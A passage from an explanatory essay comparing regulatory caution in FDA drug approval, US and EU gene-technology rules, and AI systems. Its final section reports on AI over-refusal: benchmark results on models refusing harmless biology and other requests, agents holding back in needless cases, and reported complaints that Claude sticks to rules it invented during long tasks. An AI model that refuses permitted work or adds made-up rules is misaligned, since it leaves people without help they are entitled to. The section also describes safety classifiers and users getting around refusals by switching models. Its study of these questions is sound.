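|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

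For pancreatic cancer, refusing a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, so patients should accept a much higher risk that a useless drug will be approved. For prostate cancer, which most patients live with for years, refusing a good drug is slightly less bad than approving a useless one. In the final version of their study, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the acceptable risk of approving a useless drug at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. On these figures, a fixed threshold of 2.5 percent is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lax for the milder ones.

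For milder diseases, the model is mainly an argument for larger trials, because its finding that the FDA's standard is too lax depends on them. In a trial with 2,414 patients in each half, the model's formula gives a threshold of 1.5 percent even if both errors are equally bad, because a trial that large can keep both rare. In a conventional trial with 1,150 patients in each half, the same formula gives about 5 percent for prostate cancer, which is looser than the FDA's standard. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that a trial of that size would suit only a disease with a severity of about 0.02, milder than any of the 25 diseases.

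The figure for pancreatic cancer is probably too high. The model counts the full severity of the disease as the harm of refusing an effective drug, as if the drug were a cure, but many new cancer drugs extend life by only a few months. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, refusing it would be about as bad as approving a useless one, and the best threshold in a trial of the same size would fall to about 8 percent. The model also assumes that half of the drugs work. If 60 percent did, the threshold for pancreatic cancer would rise to 51.2 percent. The precise numbers are therefore unreliable, but the threshold for the deadliest diseases stays well above 2.5 percent even when the drug is far from a cure.

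Critics have made selective use of the study. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, cites it to support the view that the FDA is far too conservative. The agency is also less rigid in practice than in the model. It has traditionally asked for two successful trials, which a useless drug would pass only about once in 1,600 attempts (0.025 × 0.025), but it often accepts one for cancer and rare diseases. In 2022 it approved Relyvrio, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, on the evidence of one small trial. A larger trial found no benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2024. A regulator that followed the model would regularly make this kind of mistake, and would accept that in exchange for approving the drugs that worked.

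### Buyers' clubs and the right to try

From the late 1980s, some AIDS patients formed buyers' clubs rather than wait for the FDA. The clubs imported unapproved drugs and sold them to members at low prices. Nobody kept a full count of their customers. In 1988 the agency said it would generally let people bring in small amounts for their own use. Several of the clubs' most popular products, including dextran sulfate and an egg extract called AL-721, turned out not to work, though a few others later won approval. The clubs showed that patients badly wanted alternatives, but they did not show that the FDA was withholding many good ones.

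The Right to Try Act of 2018 put a similar bypass into federal law. A patient who has a life-threatening disease and has run out of approved treatments can ask a company for a drug that has passed the first stage of human testing, without the FDA's permission. About 40 states had already passed such laws, following a model from the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian group.

Few patients have used the act. The FDA's published summaries list only about a dozen drugs supplied under it in its first five years. The agency's own programme for access to unapproved drugs, expanded access, is far larger. GAO found that the FDA allowed 99 percent of nearly 5,800 expanded access requests between 2012 and 2015.

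The FDA was evidently not the main obstacle for these patients. Companies do not have to supply a drug under either scheme, and they may decline because supplies are short or because a death outside a trial can look bad. As Econlib points out, the rules also limit what a company may charge for an unapproved drug to roughly its costs. The act was popular because people believed that the agency was keeping drugs from the dying, but it only removed the need for a permission that the agency almost never refused. It could not shorten the larger delay, which comes from the years of trials before approval.

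Congress created a much bigger gap in the FDA's control in 1994, when it let companies sell dietary supplements without approval after a campaign that portrayed the agency as a threat to people's vitamins. This response to perceived over-caution affected far more people than Right to Try and left them with many products that nobody had shown to work.

### Faster still

The FDA's leaders have recently pushed for faster review themselves. In June 2025 the agency announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promises a decision within one or two months of a complete application. Companies can receive one if their drugs serve national priorities, including lower prices and manufacturing in the United States. Critics in Congress and elsewhere have questioned the programme's legal basis and whether political favour affects who gets a voucher. A company's prices and the location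 of its factory have no bearing on whether its drug is safe, so these criteria give outsiders a reason to doubt the agency's judgement, on which its reputation depends. Reviewers who have two months can also hardly convene an advisory committee and act on its advice, and Carpenter and colleagues thought earlier deadlines had done damage at that stage.

Other changes affect the evidence the agency requires. In November 2025 its leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to so few patients that an ordinary trial is impossible. In early 2026 they said that one successful trial, with supporting evidence, would become the default requirement for approving new drugs. The one-trial default relaxes the standard for mild diseases as well as deadly ones, unlike the disease-specific thresholds in the Bayesian study.

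The FDA has also issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which formally include what researchers knew before a trial in its analysis. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the agency's decision to treat this knowledge as information from before the study rather than as personal belief. Good earlier evidence could replace the arbitrary assumption that half of all drugs work. But using earlier evidence could also let companies choose what favours them, so the guidance's effect will depend mostly on how reviewers apply it.

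It is uncertain whether the FDA can maintain its review speed. Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal* reports that missed deadlines returned during the Covid-19 pandemic after more than a decade of very high on-time rates. In 2025 the government announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said it would spare drug reviewers, but they depend on other staff to arrange meetings and inspections. The user-fee law, under which companies pay for the reviewers who made the FDA faster, expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

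## Gene technology: rules that loosened in the United States and held in Europe

Reactor and drug regulators mostly sped up when politicians or patients forced them to. In gene technology, one American agency loosened its own rules over four decades without a statute ordering it to. The European Union (EU) wrote strict rules for genetically modified (GM) crops and barely relaxed them until 2026. The American case suggests that regulators do not inevitably become over-cautious with age.

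### A pause that scientists chose

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, by joining DNA from different organisms, and to have bacteria copy it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

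In a letter published in July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and to stop putting DNA from animal viruses into them. They had reasons to think such experiments might be dangerous, but no evidence that they were. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, for an advisory committee, and NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that year.

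About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to end the pause. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Researchers could do low-risk work in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier work needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. The risk estimates were educated guesses, but the plan allowed researchers to relax the precautions once somebody had tested the estimates.

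NIH turned these conclusions into guidelines in 1976. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) recounts that some officials in NIH's parent department wanted formal regulations instead, but did not get them. Members of Congress proposed bills that would have covered private companies and given scientists less control, but none passed. NIH made compliance with the guidelines a condition of its funding, and its director could amend them on the committee's advice after inviting public comment.

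### Testing the fear

In 1977, infectious-disease specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn K-12, the strain of *E. coli* they normally used, into the cause of an epidemic. Volunteers had swallowed K-12, and it had not settled in their guts. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12. They found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself.

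NIH relaxed the guidelines in several steps between 1978 and 1983, until most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. Non-scientists had a say in these changes. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, had to approve the 1978 revision and used it to put more members of the public on the committee. There were also limits to what the committee would relax, and in 1982 it rejected a proposal from two prominent biologists to make the guidelines voluntary.

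The process was less smooth once modified organisms left the laboratory, because opponents then had reason to sue and a court could delay NIH as easily as any other agency. In 1983 NIH approved an outdoor trial of bacteria designed to protect crops from frost. Opponents sued under the same environmental statute that had halted reactor licensing after Calvert Cliffs, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the trial because NIH had not properly studied its effects. Researchers did not spray the bacteria on plants until 1987.

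### From bacteria to patients

As the original danger came to look smaller, the committee took on gene therapy, in which doctors put new genes into a patient's cells. This fits Downs's expectation that ageing bureaus widen their scope, but there were outside reasons too. In 1980 an American researcher tried the first such experiment in Italy and Israel. The Institute of Medicine describes this as an attempt to avoid the committee. NIH barred him from receiving funding. In 1982 a presidential commission asked for more attention to the ethics of gene therapy.

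By 1985 the committee had drafted more than 100 questions for researchers to answer, well before anyone had submitted a proposal for a trial. It approved the first trial in 1988. Applications multiplied in the early 1990s, and many were similar. The FDA and two kinds of local committee were also reviewing the same trials. In 1995 NIH agreed that the FDA would take the lead and that its own committee would publicly review only novel proposals. A year later NIH proposed abolishing the committee. After public resistance, NIH kept it as an adviser but removed its role in approving trials.

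Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died in a gene-therapy trial in 1999. Investigators found failures in the reporting of serious side effects and conflicts of interest among the researchers. NIH responded in 2000 by moving the committee's review ahead of local approval, so that local committees could use its advice. But the share of trials that the committee reviewed in public kept falling, from 100 percent in 1992 to 37 percent in 2002 and 20 percent in 2012. NIH had added a requirement but kept relaxing others, which differs from the ratchet that critics describe at reactors.

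NIH then asked the Institute of Medicine whether the reviews were still worthwhile. The Institute found that early fears of new contagious diseases, accidental changes to inherited DNA and harm to bystanders "have not been borne out". It advised NIH to hold a public review only if other bodies could not assess the trial and the trial involved something unfamiliar, such as a delivery method that nobody had tried in people, safety data from an unproven animal model, or possible toxic effects that few reviewers would know about.

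NIH largely followed this advice from April 2016. According to NIH's *RAC Revisions Factsheet* (2016), the agency also asked local committees to say whether a trial needed the extra review, and cut the paperwork researchers had to submit. In 2018 the heads of NIH and the FDA proposed to go further, arguing that the two agencies were duplicating work. Mezher (2018), in *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies*, notes that the FDA had approved the first three gene therapies the year before.

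After receiving 43 comments, NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials in April 2019. It renamed the committee and told it to advise on new biotechnologies in general. In its final notice, NIH (2019) argued that there was no longer enough evidence to justify treating gene therapy differently from other clinical research.

The evidence for this last step mainly concerned duplication, and some of it was weak. The committee had reviewed few trials since 2016, but one commenter pointed out that its members might have chosen to review more if the rules had let them. Others said that local committees lacked expertise and relied on the national one. The FDA reviews trials in private, so the public lost its only open discussion of them. Young (2019) adds that NIH closed its national database of gene-transfer studies.

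### How the EU approves a GM crop

European laboratory rules developed much like the American ones, and Britain relaxed its own around 1980. American and European rules diverged over crops. The United States decided in 1986 to regulate GM crops under existing laws, and had cleared 96 of them for cultivation by 2013. The EU passed a special law in 1990 that prohibited the release of any GM organism without approval, and replaced it in 2001 with a law that kept this prohibition.

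A company that wants to sell or grow a GM crop in the EU applies through a national authority. The European Food Safety Authority, a scientific agency, assesses the risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it. The vote is decisive only if at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, vote the same way. Governments have almost never reached that majority, even when they vote a second time on appeal, so the decision returns to the Commission, which usually approves imports but has been reluctant to approve cultivation.

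The scientists who assessed the crops have generally found them as safe as conventional ones. The caution came mainly from ministers, who answer to voters. At the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, critics blame officials for the caution.

The EU approved no GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, five governments declared that they would block approvals until the EU had new rules on labelling and tracing GM food. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay" to 24 of 27 applications, and that six countries had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe.

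By the time of the ruling the EU had resumed approvals, but mostly for imports. It had authorised 58 GM plants for food or animal feed by early 2015. Cultivation is another matter:

- **MON 810**, a maize that resists insects, won approval in 1998 and is the only GM crop that European farmers grow.
- **Amflora**, a potato bred for industrial starch, won approval in 2010, nearly 14 years after the first application. Its maker, BASF, gave up on it in 2012 and moved its plant-science headquarters to North Carolina.
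- **Maize 1507** had been waiting for 13 years when ministers voted on it in 2014. Nineteen of the 28 countries opposed it, too few to reject it under the voting rules, and the Commission never approved it.

In 2019 farmers in Spain and Portugal grew about 110,000 hectares of MON 810. Americans planted 71.5 million hectares of GM crops that year, about 650 times as much.

### Ten years to deal with gene editing

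Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR let a breeder change DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fall under the GM law, so a breeder needs approval even to change a single letter of DNA. The law exempts breeders who use radiation or chemicals, which create thousands of unknown mutations at random, because breeders had used those methods safely for decades before 2001.

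The judges were interpreting a law from 2001 and had no new evidence that edited plants were dangerous. The EU could change the outcome only by changing the law. According to the European Commission, governments asked it for a study in 2019, and it published the study in 2021 and proposed a new law in July 2023. The Council of the EU (2026), where governments vote, adopted its position in April 2026. Parliament approved the law on 17 June by 431 votes to 201, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*.

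The new law puts edited plants into two categories. A category 1 plant has few enough changes that conventional breeding could have produced it, and it is exempt from the GM rules once the authorities have checked it. Plants with more complicated changes fall into category 2 and still need full risk assessment and approval. Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that plants made to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production* reports that bags of category 1 seed must be labelled as such and that organic farmers may not use edited plants of either category.

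The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the judgment. Edited plants remain under the old rules until then, and the Commission still has to write the details of the checks. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, point out that the law does not give edited farm animals and microorganisms such a route.

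Two court cases could undo the EU's new GMO rules. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* lists one by the Slovak government and another by a group of growers and food companies. In taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*, the companies' lawyer says that counting the changes in a plant's DNA is misleading because a small change can have a large effect. That is true, but it applies equally to the random mutations that the old law exempts.

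### Who holds the pen

NIH could loosen its rules more easily because it had written them itself, while the EU needed the Commission, most member governments and Parliament to agree. Other attempts to loosen gene technology rules help test this explanation.

| Change | Proposed | Took effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ends its review of individual gene-therapy trials | August 2018 | April 2019 | 8 months |
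| England exempts some gene-edited plants | May 2022 | November 2025 | 3 years 6 months |
| EU exempts some gene-edited plants | July 2023 | Due July 2028 | 5 years |
| US Agriculture Department revises its rules for GM crops | October 2008 | August 2020 | 11 years 10 months |

The slowest change was at the US Agriculture Department. Its rules were formal regulations, so it had to revise them through notice-and-comment rulemaking, and it abandoned two proposals before finishing a third. In the meantime, it told companies by letter that particular plants, and in 2016 a mushroom edited not to brown, fell outside its rules. These letters were non-rule rulemaking of the kind McGarity described. A federal court struck down the finished rule in December 2024. Americans in general were evidently not better than Europeans at revising rules, and NIH was quick partly because its rules were only guidelines.

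England's experience supports the same explanation. It had the EU's rules until Brexit, and its shoppers had been as wary of GM food as those elsewhere. A government with a majority in one parliament then changed the law fairly quickly. But that government also wanted to show that Brexit had benefits, so the number of votes needed was not the only difference between England and the EU.

The comparison makes NIH look a little better than it should, because the FDA would continue to do the review that NIH was giving up. Public worry may also partly explain the legal form of the rules. American legislators let their bills die as alarm about recombinant DNA faded, whereas European governments legislated because their voters were anxious. And the power to revise a rule quickly does not determine whether it is loosened or tightened, since NIH could have tightened its guidelines every year.

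### Who stood to gain

NIH wanted to loosen the gene technology rules mostly because they restricted scientists, who expected to benefit from the research and could judge the evidence about its risks. Scientists also sat on the committee. By 1982 modified bacteria were producing human insulin for sale, so diabetics stood to gain as well.

Most of the early GM crops tolerated a herbicide or resisted insects, which saved farmers money but gave shoppers no visible benefit. Under the threshold formula, B/(B + H), a shopper who gains nothing should refuse the product at any chance of harm above zero. A shopper who saves one euro a year but fears a harm worth 10,000 euros should refuse if the yearly chance of harm exceeds about one in 10,000. Shoppers also had little reason to believe official estimates. In 1996, after years of reassurance, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease"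 had probably spread to people. The first GM soya reached Europe later that year.

Europe accepted gene technology much more readily in medicine because of the benefit. Europeans accepted insulin from modified bacteria, and in 2012 the EU approved a gene therapy, five years before the FDA approved one. Member states also vote on new medicines, but they rarely object. The voting requirement caused a deadlock over crops because governments had a political reason to vote no.

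An obvious weakness of the American arrangement was that NIH paid for the research it regulated, much as the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors it licensed. NIH's expert committee could have been too lenient for years without many outsiders noticing.

### Whether the Americans were lucky

A sceptic could say that the loosening looks wise only because no disaster followed. The absence of recorded harm to bystanders from gene therapy is limited evidence that the risk was low. NIH had registered over 1,000 trials by 2013. If each trial had a one in 1,000 chance of starting an outbreak, 1,000 trials would still have a 37 percent chance of causing none.

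The record for ordinary laboratory work is much stronger, because thousands of laboratories have put new genes into bacteria every day for decades. NIH relaxed the guidelines before that record existed, but it had experiments that tested whether K-12 could survive in people and whether bacteria carrying a virus's DNA could spread infection. Because those tests could have revealed a danger, they justified relaxing the rules for K-12 much better than a few years without an accident would have. NIH kept strict precautions for dangerous microbes, about which the tests showed little.

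Gene therapy harmed other patients besides Gelsinger. Five of 20 boys in two European trials for a severe immune disorder developed leukaemia after the treatment disrupted genes that control cell growth. The FDA suspended 27 American trials in January 2003 after the second case. Regulators could therefore tighten controls when a danger became visible, though too late for the boys who were already ill.

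The luck argument is stronger for research on dangerous viruses. In 2011 it became public that two groups with NIH funding had altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The government added special reviews for such research only afterwards. Scientists still disagree about whether the work was worth the risk, and an accident with a virus like that could kill far more people than any experiment with K-12. One such accident could make it look like a mistake to have let research funders write their own safety rules.

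### Whether Europe's strictness reflected its voters

The plaintiffs in the companies' case say that Europe grows almost no GM crops because consumers and the market oppose them, according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*. GMWatch campaigns against GM food, but surveys support the claim about consumers. In a 2010 EU survey, 61 percent of respondents opposed developing GM food and 23 percent supported it. Blocking a crop that voters reject is part of a government's job, even if its scientists consider the crop safe.

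This defence works best for the halt of 1998–2004, which ministers chose openly. It also explains why the EU decided in 2015 to let countries ban cultivation for reasons other than safety. Seventeen countries soon imposed such bans across their whole territory. They no longer had to invent a health risk, the practice the WTO panel had objected to.

Voters' values explain the years after 2018 much less well. The court applied an old definition to a technology that the definition's drafters had not foreseen, and when Parliament finally voted, it favoured looser rules by more than two to one. Some of that delay was procedural ossification. But many people still object. TASR's *Premiér* quotes the Slovak prime minister saying there is no evidence that the plants are harmless, and his country's beekeepers, bakers and hunters oppose the law, as does Greenpeace. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), which represents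 organic farmers, complains that shoppers will not be able to tell which food comes from category 1 plants.

The complaint about labels is stronger than the one about safety. In 2010 the Commission summarised 130 EU-funded research projects and concluded that GM plants were not inherently riskier than conventional ones, and the American National Academies reached a similar view on health in 2016. A label would let people who dislike the technology avoid it without stopping everyone else from buying the food, as a ban does. Europeans have not consistently avoided the technology. They import about 30 million tonnes of soya a year, mostly GM, to feed animals whose meat and milk need no GM label. Organic growers have a better case for restrictions on planting, because they can lose their certification if pollen drifts in from a neighbour's field.

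Europe's strict rules also harmed people who could not vote there. A 2014 review of 147 studies by two German economists found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average and farmers' profits by 68 percent, with larger gains in poor countries. African countries that exported food to Europe had a reason to avoid these crops. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize because it might be GM, citing fears about health and its exports to Europe. Other donors replaced much of the maize, so nobody knows how many people went hungry because of the refusal.

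## AI systems that refuse too much

Like a drug regulator, an AI system that screens requests can block what people ask for in order to prevent harm. When it is too cautious, it over-refuses, which means it refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The system's mistakes are much easier to measure than a public agency's. A drug regulator decides on a few dozen new medicines a year, and nobody can rerun a decision to see how the opposite answer would have turned out. An AI system chooses between helping and refusing millions of times a day, and researchers can send it the same harmless question repeatedly and count the refusals.

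### Where the refusals come from

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to write from enormous amounts of text. Developers then train the model on examples to refuse harmful requests. The model has to generalise from these examples and can pick up the wrong feature. If "kill" mostly appears in requests about violence, the model may refuse to help a programmer kill a process, which means stopping a running program. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) called this oversensitivity to particular words "lexical overfitting" in *XSTest*.

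Many developers also use a classifier, a separate program that estimates how likely a conversation is to be harmful. If the estimate is above a threshold set by the developer, the classifier blocks the request. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless requests. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95 percent of those and blocks 1 percent of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 blocked requests is harmful.

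Now suppose the developer raises the threshold, so that the filter catches only 80 percent of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It stops 80 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. The stricter setting stops 15 more harmful requests but blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 600 for each extra harmful one it stops. The stricter setting is a bad choice if the harmful requests are for insulting poems, but it may be a good one if they are for help with a biological weapon. Its benefit also depends on whether people who are refused can get the same help elsewhere.

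### The first tests

To measure over-refusal, researchers write harmless requests that look suspicious and count how many the model refuses. They also need a set of harmful requests, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

XSTest has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones. Llama 2, a model from Meta, fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions and partly refused another 22 percent. It refused to say where to buy a can of coke, for example, replying that it could not help with illegal drugs. Many of these refusals came from the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Without it, full refusals fell to 14 percent, and Meta dropped the prompt after criticism from Röttger and colleagues, among others. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4 percent of the safe questions, mostly ones about the private details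 of fictional characters. A model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also answered very dangerous ones.

Newer models soon answered nearly all the safe questions in XSTest, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harder ones. A language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and the benchmark kept the 80,000 that a majority of three other models judged safe. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Newer models generally refused fewer safe prompts than their predecessors.

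The correlation comes from about 1,000 especially hard prompts, which Cui and colleagues selected because at least three leading models had refused them, so models refuse these prompts much more often than those in ordinary use. The selection may also have favoured prompts that the judges had wrongly labelled safe. Cui and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the full set were harmful, but the share is probably higher among prompts that several models refused.

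### Harmless biology

A more recent test, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), shows how much refusal rates vary between models in a sensitive field. It tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed mainly in the target protein: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled microbes. It also included 15 requests explicitly aimed at causing harm. The researchers, who work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, had themselves met refusals on tasks they considered routine.

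| Share refused, May 2026 | Human proteins | Toxins and most controlled microbes | Explicitly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

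Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the harmless tasks as Opus 4.6. The older model already refused every task in the other two columns, so the change brought no measurable gain in safety. The extra caution may still help against attempts to trick the model, which the benchmark did not test. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals had the same stated reason, which suggests that a general filter produced them rather than a judgement about each task.

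Grok 4.20 refused all the explicitly harmful requests and only 3 percent of the harmless tasks, so the strong correlation in OR-Bench is not inevitable. Weidener and colleagues rated Grok best at telling the risk levels apart. But their rating counts every refusal of a toxin task as a success, even though they had presented these tasks as legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin could be part of an antidote, so some refusals in the middle column may also be over-refusals.

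A refusal does more damage when the model is running a chain of tasks, because the whole chain stops. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. The agents held back in 28.1 percent of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0 percent of the cases where they should have held back. About half of the scenarios were designed to test for needless caution, so agents probably hold back less often in everyday work, but the gap between the two error rates is still very large.

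### What the developers report

Developers' own test results, published in the system cards that accompany new models, give a much more favourable picture. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests on sensitive topics. The same model refused 32.9 percent of the human-protein tasks in RefusalBench, a rate about 140 times as high. Anthropic's figure covers a wide range of topics, while RefusalBench covers only one, which the company guards closely. A model with a low average refusal rate can therefore still refuse a small group of users very often.

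The newer system cards report similar results. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests".

In computer security, refusing harmless requests still trades off against helping with malicious ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than the previous Sonnet, but also refused more harmless ones. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

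A false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, a more powerful model released in September 2026, Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive only if its classifiers were not supposed to block it. It adds that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses on purpose, "out of an abundance of caution". A biologist can therefore learn little from a fall in this rate about whether the model will help with her work.

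### Partial answers instead of refusals

A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess what the user intends. Researchers at OpenAI found that this made the company's o3 model inconsistent. It fully answered one question about igniting fireworks but refused another that asked for the same information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method that judges the model's answer instead of the user's intent. A model trained this way can answer in full, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline with an explanation and suggest alternatives.

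During training, each answer earns a reward equal to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.2. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives 0.1. A general overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

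OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90 percent of answers safe from the model trained with the new method and 87 percent from the model trained with the old one. The reviewers found the first model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the second model's in 30 percent. On questions about dangerous biology, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's, although those two models differed in many ways besides their safety training.

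These are good results, but in the controlled comparison, automated grading found by far the largest gain in helpfulness on malicious requests, where the new model still withheld the dangerous content but offered warnings or alternatives. The gains were small on harmless and ambiguous requests, where over-refusal is the concern. *ALTSTEER* (2026) openly aims to make refusals more informative without changing which requests are refused. That is more pleasant for the user, but a researcher who needs a protein design still does not get one. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, refused more than half of the harmless protein tasks in RefusalBench.

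### Complaints and departures

Most of the evidence about how users react is anecdotal. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that customers and researchers, including the research scientist Mike Famulare, complained that the model's safeguards could block the first message of a session. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and said they triggered in under 5 percent of sessions. When they triggered, a less capable model answered instead. In computer security, the clearest warning came from OpenAI, which cautioned that the safeguards on its own GPT-6 Astra might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

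*I used to love Claude* (Grush, 2026) describes a paying customer's frustration that Claude increasingly took his questions to be more sinister than they were. This is one person's impression, and refusals were not his only reason to leave, since he had already considered moving to Google's Gemini because it was better value.

RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам себе придумывает правила* reported complaints in November 2026 that Claude was sabotaging people's work. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied this and attributed some of the cases to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks to rules it has made up during a long task. Drew Breunig, a company founder, pointed out that questioning the model afterwards proves nothing, because it tends to apologise even when its decision was right.

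The companies' response is better evidence that the complaints matter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists safeguards among the subjects of customer feedback that the new version was meant to address.

A user can get around a refusal within minutes by trying another model. In RefusalBench, several of the models that almost never refused harmless biology requests also rarely refused anything else. Mistral Large 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts at the explicitly harmful requests. A strict filter may therefore send both harmless and dangerous users to a model with almost no protection. How much this matters depends on how capable the other model is, and nobody has counted how many people switch for this reason.

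### Access for vetted users

A filter uses only the text of a request, which may look the same whether a hospital's security team or a criminal wrote it. Trusted-access programmes deal with this by checking who the user is. Anthropic sells two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and computer security, while Mythos has looser ones. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through programmes that Anthropic recently expanded.

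OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced security functions first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests that could have good or bad uses when they come from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

The formula B/(B + H) supports using different thresholds for different people, because vetting lowers the probability that a request is harmful. If one in 10,000 ordinary users asking a certain question is dangerous, but only one in a million vetted users is, a developer can reasonably answer the vetted users and refuse the others. But vetting is itself a form of approval regulation. A student or a small laboratory may find it harder to qualify than a large company, and the developer can mistakenly admit dangerous users or reject harmless ones.

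### Easier to correct than an agency

Developers can change a threshold within weeks, without publishing a proposal or defending it in court, whereas OSHA took an average of 93 months to complete a standard. Fable 5.1 came out about three months after Fable 5 and produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at its launch. Fable 5.2 followed about ten weeks later, and Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that it has fewer unnecessary blocks and equally robust safeguards. These performance claims are the company's own.

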